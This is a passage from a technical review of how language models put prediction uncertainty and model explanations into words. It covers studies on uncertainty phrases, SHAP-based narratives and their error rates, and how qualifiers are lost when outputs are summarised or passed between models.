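One possible reason is that the LLMs could not work out the spread from 100 raw numbers. Some of the differences would be hard for anyone to detect. The standard deviations (a standard measure of spread) for k = 850 and k = 950 differ by about 6%, while a standard deviation estimated from 100 draws is typically off by about 7%. To test this, the researchers reran the experiment with the exact values of m and k in the prompt. This did not improve ordering or consistency for any model, and several of the smaller models got slightly worse. However, the situation described in the prompt influenced the scores less.

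Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude from this that the LLMs' difficulty is in putting known numbers into words. The result makes poor arithmetic an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether the LLMs chose words badly or answered a different question from the one the researchers scored.

The score is also a poor guide to how bad the answers were. A program that picked uncertainty phrases at random would put about half of the pairs in the right order and would almost certainly use all seven phrases, so it would score about 0.5. That is higher than all nine models scored, even though random phrases would be useless in a medical report. The researchers reran the scoring with weaker penalties and with none, and GPT-5.4 came first every time, so its lead over the other models is real. But a score of 0.37 is hard to interpret on its own.

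#### Scoring by k or by spread

The paper defines predictive uncertainty in terms of variance, the square of the standard deviation, but its main score uses k. The two can disagree, because a Beta curve with a peak near 0 or 1 is narrower than one with a peak near 0.5 and the same k. The variance of a curve with mean μ is

$$\text{variance} = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{k+1}, \qquad \mu = m + \frac{1-2m}{k}$$

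A forecast with m = 0.05 and k = 50 has a mean of 0.068 and a standard deviation of 0.035. A second forecast with m = 0.45 and k = 150 is more spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.040. An LLM that calls the 5% forecast "somewhat certain" and the 45% forecast "somewhat uncertain" therefore ranks them correctly by spread, but the main score counts this pair as wrong because the 45% forecast has the higher k.

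Spread seems a fairer standard than k, because the LLMs saw only the list of probabilities and were told to describe how uncertain the prediction was. The argument for k is that, if it represents an amount of evidence, the 5% forecast rests on a third as much, and some people would therefore call it less certain.

When the researchers scored the same answers by variance instead of k, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57, Qwen3-32B's from 0.33 to 0.54, GPT-4.1-mini's from 0.23 to 0.46 and Olmo3-7B's from 0.28 to 0.42. Standard deviation and two other measures of spread gave nearly the same results. The paper's claim that no model passed 0.40 is therefore limited to scoring by k.

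Another check seems to conflict with this one. When the researchers scored the answers against the mean and variance of the 100 numbers the LLMs saw, GPT-5.4's uncertainty score rose only to 0.39. The variance of 100 draws is usually close to the variance of the curve they came from, so one would expect a score near 0.57. The two results would be consistent if the researchers converted the sample variance back into an estimate of k before scoring.

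#### Uncertainty about the estimate or about the event

The wording of the instructions, rather than GPT-5.4's skill, may explain the higher scores. As the first section explained, "uncertain" can describe either the estimate or the event. The sample prompt in the paper's appendix asks for "uncertainty in the predicted risk", which means the estimate. But all ten paraphrased instructions listed there refer to the event. Some ask "how uncertain the event is", and others ask for "the uncertainty that the event will occur". An LLM that took these literally would describe a forecast near 50% as uncertain and one near 5% as certain, regardless of spread.

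This reading would produce a recognisable pattern in the scores. Consider two simple rules, each using four phrases:

- The spread rule moves to a less certain phrase when the standard deviation passes 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03.
- The event rule ignores spread. It uses the most certain phrase when m is 0.05 or 0.95, the next when m is 0.15 or 0.85, the next when m is 0.25 or 0.75, and the least certain phrase for everything in between.

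Applying both rules to the study's 100 curves gives these ordering scores:

| | Scored by k | Scored by variance |
|---|---|---|
| Spread rule | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Event rule | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.37 | 0.57 |

The event rule does no better than chance when scored by k, since every value of m appears with every value of k. It does much better when scored by variance, because forecasts near 50% have wider curves for the same k. GPT-5.4's two scores are close to the event rule's. Random mistakes in applying the spread rule would not explain them, since mistakes would lower both scores. An LLM that followed the spread rule but made enough mistakes to score 0.57 by variance would still score about 0.52 by k. Scoring by variance instead of k also raised the other three models' scores by half or more, compared with about an eighth for the spread rule.

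This comparison uses only averages, and other rules could produce the same pair of numbers. The stored answers could settle this by showing whether the phrases change as k rises while m stays fixed. If they don't, the LLMs were describing the event, and a doctor would get misleading information about which forecast to trust. For example, a forecast of 45% with k = 950 has a standard deviation of 0.016, about half that of the 5% forecast with k = 50, but an LLM that followed the event rule would describe the 45% forecast as less certain.

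It would also change how developers should fix the problem. An LLM that can't put spread into words needs training or a fixed table of phrases, but one that misunderstands the question may only need a clearer prompt, such as one asking how far the model's risk estimates differ from each other. Nobody seems to have tested whether a clearer prompt helps.

#### The default to moderate phrases

The study contained no very uncertain forecasts, which also makes the moderate phrases less strange. Standard deviations ran from about 0.007 to 0.07, and 90 of the 100 forecasts were below 0.04. In the widest forecast, 95% of the curve lies between about 0.32 and 0.59. The interval for the heart-attack patient in the first section, whose risk could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.08 to 0.58, was almost twice as wide. A completely uninformed forecast, with every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible,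 would have a standard deviation of 0.29.

"Completely uncertain" therefore fits none of the 100 forecasts. "Completely certain" doesn't really fit any either, since the estimates within each list varied. An LLM that avoided both phrases for these reasons and ordered everything else perfectly would score 0.83.

The LLMs also had no way of knowing what counted as a wide spread. Probabilities run from 0 to 1, so a list centred on 0.95 is clearly near the top. But a standard deviation of 0.07 is high only compared with those of the other 99 forecasts, and each prompt contained just one forecast. Similarly, when the prompt supplied k, an LLM had little basis for deciding whether 350 called for "somewhat certain" or "highly certain", because it didn't know that the values ran from 50 to 950. A person given one list at a time might well have kept to moderate phrases too, though the study had no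 human comparison group.

LLMs may also avoid the ends of rating scales in general. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), which studies LLMs as scorers of clinical tests, cites several experiments in which LLMs grading texts clustered their scores towards the middle. This tendency can't be the whole explanation for GPT-5.4, because that model used all seven likelihood phrases, including the most extreme.

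The researchers also tried a shorter list of uncertainty phrases, without "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain". If the LLMs could rank the forecasts but were choosing mild phrases out of caution, removing those phrases might have revealed the ranking. Instead, the scores fell further, and none of the eight models tested with this list scored above 0.24. However, the shorter list had no suitable phrase for a moderately wide forecast, because it jumped from "highly certain" to "considerably uncertain". GPT-5.4's likelihood score also fell, from 0.96 to 0.79, when the researchers cut the list of likelihood phrases to five, so the results depend a good deal on which phrases are available.

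If the explaining LLM describes every case the same way, for whatever reason, readers can't tell from the explanations which predictions are more reliable, even when the upstream model measures its own uncertainty well.

### Later tests and untested conditions

The closest later test is an experiment by Petridis and colleagues, published in August 2026, in which numbers were converted to phrases and back. Three models appear in both studies, and each performed about equally well in both. GPT-5.4's final number was 5.0 points from the original on average, compared with 27 to 28 points for Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. Mistral-7B's results were not statistically distinguishable from chance.

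Their results also fill a gap in the earlier study, which had too few large models to show whether size matters. Within the same family, larger models did better. Gemma4-26B had an average error of 7.6, compared with 20.7 for Gemma4-8B. The error was 4.6 for GPT-5, 9.0 for GPT-5.4-mini and 26.8 for GPT-5.4-nano. Choosing a phrase for a single probability therefore seems to be mainly a problem for small models. A hospital might still choose a small model to save money or keep patient data on its own computers, and it couldn't assume that GPT-5.4's results apply to that model.

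Petridis and colleagues asked only about likelihood. No one appears to have repeated the uncertainty half of the experiment with newer models or with predictions from a real upstream model. The evidence that LLMs describe predictive uncertainty badly therefore comes from one study, which used one large commercial model and a scoring method with the problems described above.

Real predictions could make the task harder or easier. Every curve in the study had a single smooth peak. A real upstream model might produce two clusters of estimates, say around 10% and around 60%, and no phrase on either list would describe that well. But real forecasts could also differ much more in how uncertain they are, and a standard deviation of 0.01 is easier to distinguish from 0.15 than from 0.04.

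Choosing from a list is also a different task from writing an explanation. The prompt listed the likelihood phrases from "virtually certain" down to "exceptionally unlikely", which probably made it easier for the LLMs to keep them in order. The list ruled out vague words such as "possible", but it also prevented the LLMs from writing something more informative, such as "about 30%, and almost certainly between 20% and 45%". An LLM that is bad at choosing between "somewhat certain" and "highly certain" might still be good at copying an interval into a sentence.

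Answers may also become less stable when an LLM has to write more than a phrase. Petridis and colleagues asked models what number a phrase stands for, first asking for just the number and then for a few sentences of reasons as well. Giving reasons made the answers more stable for most phrases, but for "possible", it made the answers of GPT-5.4 and several other large models vary much more. These models were interpreting a phrase rather than choosing one, so this is only weak evidence that GPT-5.4 might lose its perfect consistency in a full report.

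An LLM that writes freely can also leave the probability out. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues mention a 2025 study, *Large language models and communication of medical probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker), which found that LLMs were less likely to explain a probability when the medical situation was more serious or the user sounded anxious. The LLMs in the nine-model experiment could not leave the probability out because they had to choose a phrase every time.

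The prompts contained no details about individual cases either. The cancer prompt mentioned a patient's "clinical characteristics" but did not list any. GPT-5.4 therefore achieved its near-perfect score on likelihood without being given any information that could conflict with the upstream model's forecast. All the prompts were also in English, and Tang and colleagues' results for GPT-4 in Chinese suggest that the match between phrases and numbers can change with the language.

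## Errors and omissions in prose explanations of model predictions

An LLM explaining a prediction usually writes a whole paragraph, mostly about why the upstream model made that prediction. The reasons often come from SHAP, a method that assigns each input a share of the prediction. Researchers have measured how accurately LLMs describe these shares, but they have studied much less what the same paragraphs convey about confidence.

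### From SHAP values to a narrative

SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Let F be the set of all inputs, and f(S) the model's average prediction when it knows only the inputs in the set S. The share of input i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

To calculate an input's share of a prediction, one adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the prediction changes when that input is added. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk with no information about a patient, 20% with only her age, 14% with only her blood pressure, and 30% with both. Age adds 10 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, so its share is 13 points. The same method gives blood pressure a share of 7 points. The two shares add up to the full 20-point rise from 10% to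 30%.

The shares add up in this way whether or not the prediction is right, so SHAP values alone don't indicate how reliable the model is.

To produce a narrative, a program calculates the shares, sorts them by size, and pastes the largest into a prompt along with the value and a description of each input. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) gave LLMs the four most important inputs and asked for about ten sentences. The LLMs had to make clear how important each input was and whether it raised or lowered the prediction, and suggest why. One narrative explains a 55% chance that a football team wins a Man of the Match award. The team's two goals raised the chance, and its low number of shots reduced it.

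A shortened list of factors can leave out most of the explanation for a forecast. *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports LLM explanations of forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. In its printed example, the baseline is 152.00 kWh and the forecast is 175.44 kWh, but the contributions of the five listed factors add up to only 5.35 kWh. The other 18.09 kWh would have to come from four earlier weeks of consumption that are missing from the list. The LLM's text lists last week's consumption as the strongest factor, at about 12 kWh, but omits that the listed factors together account for less than a quarter of the rise.

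### Comparing a narrative with its source table

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also developed an automatic check for such narratives. It works as follows:

1. A program stores the SHAP table, which contains each input's rank by importance, its sign (whether it raised or lowered the prediction) and its value.
2. A second LLM reads the narrative. Its prompt names and describes the inputs but doesn't include their SHAP values.
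3. For each input in the narrative, this LLM writes down the rank, sign and value that the text gives or implies. If the text gives no value, it leaves that field empty.
4. A fixed rule compares each entry with the table and marks it as right or wrong.
5. Averaging the results gives a rank accuracy, a sign accuracy and a value accuracy.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) gives an example of a narrative about a student's exam that covers four inputs and makes three errors. The narrative lists how often the student goes out as 5, but the table has 4. It says weekend drinking raises the chance of passing, but the table shows it lowering the chance. It also swaps the importance ranks of going out and past failures. Value accuracy and sign accuracy are each 3/4, and rank accuracy is 2/4 because the swap puts two inputs in the wrong place.

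The check seems to work well for obvious errors. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues generated 60 narratives from scrambled tables, and the check flagged all of them. It also flagged 8 of 60 narratives written by people, and 7 of those contained real mistakes or ambiguous wording. But scrambling a table usually creates several errors at once, so this result doesn't show how often the check would miss a single wrong sign.

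A narrative loses no points for leaving out a number under either paper's scoring. Suppose it gives values for three of its four inputs and gets two right. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues ignore the missing value and give the narrative 2/3. He and Martens count the missing value as correct and give it 3/4, so a narrative that only says a student has "many" absences gets full marks for that value.

The check also doesn't cover the predicted probability, because the second LLM extracts only facts about the inputs. If a narrative reported the football team's 55% chance as 75%, its wording error would be 20 points, but it could still get a perfect score.

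### How often narratives misstate the table

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested four LLMs on 60 predictions about football awards, credit risk and student exams. The predictions came from a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They repeated the test four times, so the table gives ranges. The last row shows the 100 narratives that He and Martens started with, which also cover diabetes and strokes. All figures are percentages of the inputs described.

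| Writer | Wrong rank | Wrong sign | Wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.5–9.6 | 1.3–1.7 | 1.3–3.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.2–12.1 | 1.2–1.7 | 1.6–1.8 |
| Mistral Large | 13.3–16.2 | 0.4–1.7 | 1.1–1.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 17.1–18.0 | 3.8 | 0–0.6 |
| People | 3.4–6.4 | 2.5–2.9 | 4.6–6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (He and Martens) | 10.0 | 4.2 | 1.0 |

LLMs mostly copied numbers correctly but had more trouble conveying which inputs mattered most. Some ranking errors are harmless, such as swapping the third and fourth most important inputs, and some arise only because the wording is ambiguous. Sign errors are rarer but worse, because they lead the reader to think an input raised a risk when it lowered it.

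Small error rates per input add up over a paragraph. In He and Martens's starting set, 31 of the 100 narratives contained at least one error. That set is somewhat worse than usual, because He and Martens generated it four times and kept the worst version to leave room for improvement.

More detailed instructions reduced the errors. In the 2024 test, rank accuracy for the four LLMs ranged from 64% to 80% with a short prompt and from 82% to 93% with the long prompt, which contained the same data and told the LLM to pay attention to rank and sign. Sign accuracy ranged from 77% to 92% with the short prompt and from 96% to 99% with the long one.

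Including sample narratives in the prompt seems to make explanations less accurate. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to write 2,197 narratives about house prices, student exams, poisonous mushrooms and PDF files containing malware. GPT-4o also graded them. With the simplest prompt, it graded all the narratives as accurate. Average accuracy fell to 82% when the prompt included one human-written narrative as a style example, and to 78% with five. Adding examples that the system had generated and graded itself raised the best result to 95%. However, the separate scores for the nine datasets under the two best settings average only 80%, so the 95% probably doesn't cover all nine equally.

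The grader caused part of that drop. It gave one set of PDF narratives an accuracy of zero, apparently because they described files as "large" and it had no information about typical file sizes. Zytek and colleagues also found a correct mushroom narrative that the grader had marked as wrong. Still, Lukassen and colleagues found a similar pattern with other judges in their electricity study. They collected 660 explanations from three LLMs, using eight prompting methods and four forecasting models, and had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 score them from 1 to 5. Accuracy averaged 4.70 with plain instructions and 4.33 when the prompt included four examples.

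The choice of LLM accounted for about 20% of the variation in accuracy scores, and the prompting method for about 14%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 both averaged about 4.7 for accuracy, compared with 4.2 for the much smaller Llama-3-8B. Including SHAP values in the prompt made no measurable difference. The scores are overall ratings, so they don't show how many signs, ranks or values were wrong.

### When the table contradicts common sense

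Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also gave the LLMs false tables, in which they had reversed the order of importance and flipped every sign. In such a table, scoring goals might reduce a team's chance of an award. A faithful narrative would repeat these false effects, but the LLMs restored the original sign for 15% to 31% of the inputs, depending on the model and the run. On genuine tables, they got at most about 4% of signs wrong. In the student data, they most often corrected the effect of past failures, where the flipped sign was probably hardest to justify.

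The corrections were right in this experiment because the researchers had falsified the tables. In a genuine table, an odd sign may accurately describe what the upstream model does. He and Martens found a case in which a lack of family support raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the LLM wrote that it lowered the chance. An odd sign can be a warning that the model has learned something spurious from its training data. If the LLM corrects the sign without saying so, an unreliable model looks sensible, and the reader loses one of the few clues about reliability that a SHAP table can provide.

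The experiment left the predicted probabilities unchanged, so it doesn't show whether LLMs would also tone down a probability they find implausible. Belem and colleagues' results suggest they might.

### Revising the narrative with critics

He and Martens tried to remove the errors by repeatedly checking and revising the narrative. One LLM extracts the narrative's claims, and a fixed rule lists those that don't match the table. The LLM then revises the narrative in response to another prompt. In the simplest version, the feedback identifies only the input and the type of error, for example that the sign for weekend drinking is wrong. Other versions add a critic that supplies the correct rank, sign or value.

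With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the simplest feedback, the number of narratives with errors fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. Wrong signs disappeared, and wrong ranks fell from 9.5% of inputs to 1%. Mistral Medium 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 needed more explicit feedback. After two revisions, Mistral still had 21 faulty narratives with the simplest feedback and 8 with a critic, while DeepSeek had 14 and 5. He and Martens suggest that Claude and GPT-5 could find the right answer themselves by rechecking the SHAP table in the prompt.

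These results probably overstate the improvement somewhat. The loop revised each narrative until the extracting LLM found no mismatch, and the same kind of extraction then produced the final score. Any error that the extraction missed would have stayed in the text and counted as correct. He and Martens did not search for such cases because they expected them to be rare. However, some of the remaining "errors" were false alarms about arguably correct narratives.

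In another setup, five LLMs extracted the claims and voted. With the simplest feedback, this reduced the number of faulty narratives from Claude from 3 to 1. With a critic, the number from DeepSeek rose from 5 to 9, apparently because weaker models outvoted it on ambiguous sentences.

Much of the progress was lost when He and Martens added a second critic to improve the prose, which suggested smoother transitions and a more logical order. After two revisions with this critic, 28 of Claude's narratives and 47 of Mistral's were faulty. Some suggestions grouped related inputs, which disrupted the order of importance, and others reversed an effect to fit common sense.

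Follow-up questions might create the same kind of pressure. A reader who asks why less family support would help a student invites the LLM to produce a more plausible story. The four studies here tested only written narratives, so their error rates may not hold for conversations with chat systems that explain predictions, such as TalkToModel.

### What the prompts leave out

A narrative can describe every input correctly and still leave the reader with no idea how far to trust the prediction. The four studies differ in whether the LLM had the information it needed to address this:

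| Study | Prediction in the prompt | Test error in the prompt | What the narrative had to convey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zytek and colleagues | No | No | Inputs, their values and the direction of each effect |
| Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues | Yes, as a probability | No | Importance and direction of each input; the sample text also gives the probability |
| He and Martens | Yes, as a probability | No | The prediction, then the four main inputs |
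| Lukassen and colleagues | Yes, in kWh | Yes | Reasons for the forecast and how much confidence to place in it |

In Explingo, the prompt didn't contain the prediction. A narrative could get full marks for completeness by covering every input, its value and the direction of its effect, without giving the predicted house price or the typical error of such predictions. The two studies that gave the LLM a probability did better, but without test results the LLM could not report whether that probability was calibrated.

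Lukassen and colleagues' example shows what is missing. A shortened version of its explanation might read:

> The model forecasts 175 kWh for next week, about 15% above its baseline of 152 kWh. Last week's consumption adds about 12 kWh, and the time of year takes off about 8 kWh.

A second version could add one sentence:

> On past weeks, the model's forecasts were wrong by about 21 kWh on average.

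Both versions agree with the SHAP table, so the extraction check would give them the same score. But if the same forecast and shares came from the weakest model in the study, a small neural network with an average error of 33 kWh, only the second version would have to change. A household deciding how much to budget for electricity would want to know how accurate the model is.

The LLM's original explanation included the error because the prompt contained it and asked for an explanation of "how much confidence can be placed in" the forecast. The explanation gave an expected range of about 150 to 200 kWh, which is the forecast plus or minus the model's root mean squared error (RMSE), a measure of typical error that gives large misses extra weight. If errors follow a bell curve, about a third of outcomes fall outside such a range, which a reader would not guess from the word "reasonably" in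 the explanation. Six of the study's twelve forecasts missed by more than their model's RMSE. The researchers picked weeks in which the models' errors differed clearly, so the usual rate may be lower.

Lukassen and colleagues also had the LLM judges take the role of a non-technical user and rate how well each explanation helped them tell how accurate the forecast was likely to be. DeepSeek-R1's explanations averaged 4.78 out of 5, GPT-4o's 4.28 and Llama-3-8B's 3.99. Adding SHAP values, or values from a similar method called LIME, did not raise the ratings, as one would expect, since these values contain no information about error. Including examples in the prompt produced the highest average of any prompting method, 4.53. The example printed in the paper ends by comparing the forecast with the model's RMSE, so the LLMs may have copied that comparison.

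More statistics in the prompt did not guarantee a more helpful explanation. The prompt for SARIMAX, a classical statistical forecasting model, also included a full technical summary with standard errors. Among explanations written without SHAP or LIME, those for SARIMAX got the lowest rating, 4.12, compared with 4.29 to 4.54 for the other models. This might be because SARIMAX is hard to explain in plain language, rather than because of the extra numbers.

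The judges rated whether an explanation made the forecast's accuracy clear, so an overconfident explanation could score well and still mislead readers. The ratings also don't show whether the LLMs expressed less confidence in the neural network's forecasts than in those of XGBoost, the most accurate model by most measures.

A test error measures a model's average performance, so it is the same for every forecast from that model. It can't show that next week is harder to predict than most. Showing that requires an interval or a set of samples for the individual forecast, and none of the four studies included either in the prompt.

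## Loss of qualifiers in summaries and handoffs between models

An explaining LLM often works near the end of a chain of models. For example, one model searches for evidence, a second picks an answer, and a third writes it up for the reader. Each *handoff* of output from one model to the next can drop information about uncertainty, which later models usually can't recover. This information can also be lost if another LLM shortens the finished explanation.

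### What a bare answer leaves out

Suppose a diagnostic model chooses between appendicitis and gastroenteritis and passes only its choice to the explaining LLM. It gives appendicitis a probability of 0.51 for one child and 0.98 for another, but the LLM receives "appendicitis" both times. If the diagnostic model is calibrated, that diagnosis is wrong for 49% of children given the first probability and 2% of children given the second.

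Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, a position paper from June, describe this loss formally. Let π be the upstream model's probabilities for the possible answers, Φ the rule that picks one answer, and g any estimate of uncertainty that the next model makes from that answer alone. Then

$$\Phi(\pi_1) = \Phi(\pi_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(\Phi(\pi_1)) = g(\Phi(\pi_2))$$

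So if two cases produce the same answer, the next model has to treat them as equally uncertain. Shi and colleagues measure the loss with entropy, which is highest when all options are equally likely and zero when only one is possible:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi(y)$$

With logarithms to base 2, the near-tie has an entropy of 1.00 and the confident choice 0.14. After the handoff, both are zero.

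At best, the explaining LLM can learn how often such answers are right on average, which is 74.5% of the time if the two kinds of case are equally common. An LLM that attached 74.5% to every answer would be calibrated overall, but its confidence would be 23.5 points too high for the first child and too low for the second by the same amount. A doctor who orders a scan whenever the chance of error exceeds 10% would scan both children, and a doctor with a threshold of 30% would scan neither. With the original probabilities of 51% and 98%, both doctors would scan only the first child.

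The LLM might also give no probability and write "The child has appendicitis". If a flat statement like this counts as 100%, the wording error is 49 points for the first child and 2 for the second. Shi and colleagues use the term *confidence laundering* for this kind of failure, in which an uncertain choice is passed on without any sign of doubt, so the next component relies on it too much. In one of their invented examples, the question is where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The search results credit two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. If the searching model passes on only that Zimmer wrote the soundtrack and was born in Germany, the next model has no sign that the question was ambiguous.

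The formal argument assumes that the next model receives only the answer. Many LLMs that write explanations also receive the question, the patient's data or the search results, and can use these to estimate how doubtful the answer is. That estimate may be useful, but it isn't the upstream model's reported confidence.

### Passing on a score, a description or internal states

Shi and colleagues also ran a small experiment on what a handoff should contain. They used Qwen-1.5B, a very small LLM, and HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from several sources. The LLM saw only the question, wrote a web search query, read the results and answered. The researchers repeated this 20 times per question, grouped the answers by meaning, and calculated the entropy of the groups. They labelled questions with high entropy as uncertain, then tested how well a second component could identify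 those questions from four kinds of handoff:

| Passed on | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 0.703 |
| Answer and uncertainty score | 0.667 | 0.767 |
| Answer and text about the uncertainty | 0.785 | 0.792 |
| Answer and internal states of the LLM | 0.874 | 0.893 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the network's internal states, the numbers it computes while writing its answer, preserve uncertainty that a score or a sentence would lose.

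The experiment is weak evidence against scores, though. The "uncertain" label comes from applying a cut-off to a single number, the entropy, so passing on that number would have given a perfect AUROC. The score used in the experiment must have been poor, and the paper doesn't explain how the score or the text was produced. Internal states may still have a practical advantage, since calculating the entropy takes 20 runs per question.

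The accuracy figures are also less impressive when compared with a simple baseline. In a breakdown of 600 questions by difficulty, 79% counted as uncertain. If the test questions had a similar mix, a component that always answered "uncertain" would have been right 79% of the time, more often than the first two handoffs and as often as the third. The breakdown also used a high cut-off, counting a question as uncertain only if its answers had an entropy of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Twenty answers split evenly between two options have an entropy of 0.23, so a near-tie between two answers, the case that motivates the paper, would have counted as certain.

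Shi and colleagues don't want internal states to replace scores and text, which they consider useful when the risk is simple or easy to put into words. They note that passing on internal states requires access to the upstream model and a downstream model that can accept them, which rules out many commercial systems. People also can't read internal states, so Shi and colleagues recommend adding a readable summary. These limits are severe for explanations of risk scores. A model made of decision trees, such as the appendicitis model in the first section, has no internal states to pass on, so its developers have to rely on numbers and words.

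### Qualifiers in summaries of research

Words can carry uncertainty across a handoff only if the next LLM keeps them. The largest test of this concerns scientific findings. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways in which a summary can make a broader claim than its source:

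- It replaces a statement about particular people with a *generic*, an unquantified statement about a whole category. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), in *Generics in science communication*, give the example "statins reduce cardiovascular events".
- It changes the past tense to the present, so that a result from one sample becomes a general fact.
- It turns a finding into a recommendation.

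In one trial, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the doses, the comparison with a placebo and the length of the trial.

The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained at least one of these broad claims. Twenty of the abstracts themselves did. The second column gives the results when the prompt included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

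| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

Newer models mostly did worse than older ones from the same company, with ChatGPT-4.5 as the main exception. Test conditions could account for some of the difference. The table's results for older models come from an API at a temperature of 0.7, while most of the newer models ran on their public websites, where the settings are unknown. But the two Llama models ran under the same conditions, and the newer one did far worse, so the conditions can't explain the whole difference. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training on human ratings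 is partly responsible, because raters may prefer confident and widely applicable answers, but they didn't test this. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, so current models may behave differently.

The paper recommends Claude for summarising research because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, but Claude's results were almost the same as ChatGPT's. ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41 broad summaries, which was just statistically significant (p = 0.047), and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40, which just missed significance (p = 0.064). Both models made roughly twice as many broad claims as the abstracts did.

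Asking for accuracy made the problem worse in every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 seems to work better, as it reduced the odds of a broad claim by 76%. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared LLM summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries of the same articles written by experts for doctors. The experts' summaries made broad claims about as often as the articles did, so the problem isn't inherent in summarising. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times higher in the LLM summaries than in the experts'.

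Peters and Chin-Yee measured whether each summary stayed within what its source claimed. They didn't check whether the evidence supported the broader claims, so a broader claim could still be true.

Their examples also show why counting hedges isn't enough. One abstract stated that, among patients having a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis, aspirin "resulted in" more blood clots within 90 days than enoxaparin. Llama 3.3 wrote that the study "suggests" enoxaparin "is more effective" at preventing clots after such operations. The summary added a hedge, but it dropped the 90-day period and turned one trial's result into a general rule. Information about a model's reliability could easily change in a similar way. "In tests at one hospital, 84% of the patients it flagged had the disease" might become "the model appears to identify the disease reliably", which sounds cautious but leaves out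 the number and the hospital.

### Overstatement in the source

Some qualifiers are lost before an LLM starts summarising, because an abstract can state a result more strongly than the discussion does. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, to rate about 14,000 articles from eight journals. The model scored how strongly each article stated its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion, on a scale from 1 to 10. In six journals, covering subjects such as healthcare, electronics and chemistry, the claims were weakest in the discussion. In the humanities and social science journals, claims were similarly strong in all three sections.

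An LLM that can read only the abstract, perhaps because the article is behind a paywall, may therefore start from an overstated claim. If it then broadens that claim, as the models in Peters and Chin-Yee's study did, its summary will overstate the findings even more. But Thelwall didn't examine any summaries, and the ratings come from one LLM scoring articles from one publisher. The LLM also rated all three sections in a single answer, so learned patterns in how abstracts usually sound may have influenced the scores.

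### Hedges in summaries of speech

*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) compares the frequency of hedging words in the transcripts of 74 long Japanese health videos with their frequency in summaries written by Qwen2-7B. Conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "kind of" and "I wonder", fell by about four-fifths, to 9 per 1,000 words. Formal hedges, such as "probably" and "in some cases", rose slightly, to 5 per 1,000 words.

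Words that express certainty also became rarer, so the summaries did not simply become more assertive. Some of the lost hedges probably mattered little, since people often say "kind of" out of habit rather than from doubt. But "might" was also on the conversational list, and losing it can change a medical claim. The higher rate of formal hedges is only mildly reassuring, because a summary is much shorter than its transcript and can contain fewer hedges even at a higher rate. The rate also doesn't show whether a hedge is still attached to the right claim.

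Wake and colleagues then asked a second LLM whether each video was medically sound. One of the researchers had labelled 64 of the videos as misleading and 10 as sound. The LLM accepted 1 misleading video and 4 sound ones when it was given the full transcripts, but 32 misleading videos and 8 sound ones when it was given the summaries. The summaries therefore made it more likely to accept videos in general.

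Lost hedges can't fully explain why the LLM accepted misleading videos. When it instead received selected sentences in their original wording, hedging did not change significantly, but it still accepted nine misleading videos. In a check of eight videos, the selection had missed 77% of the relevant sentences, so the missing content may have mattered more than the missing hedges.

### Whether the next model uses the uncertainty it receives

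Even when a handoff preserves information about uncertainty, the next model may not use it well. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *Smarter Together*, tested this with conformal prediction sets, the sets of candidate answers described in the first section. They trained a small model to classify heart recordings into five diagnoses and sleep recordings into five stages, and calibrated its sets to contain the right label about 95% of the time. The sets held an average of 2.8 labels for heart recordings and 1.6 for sleep recordings.

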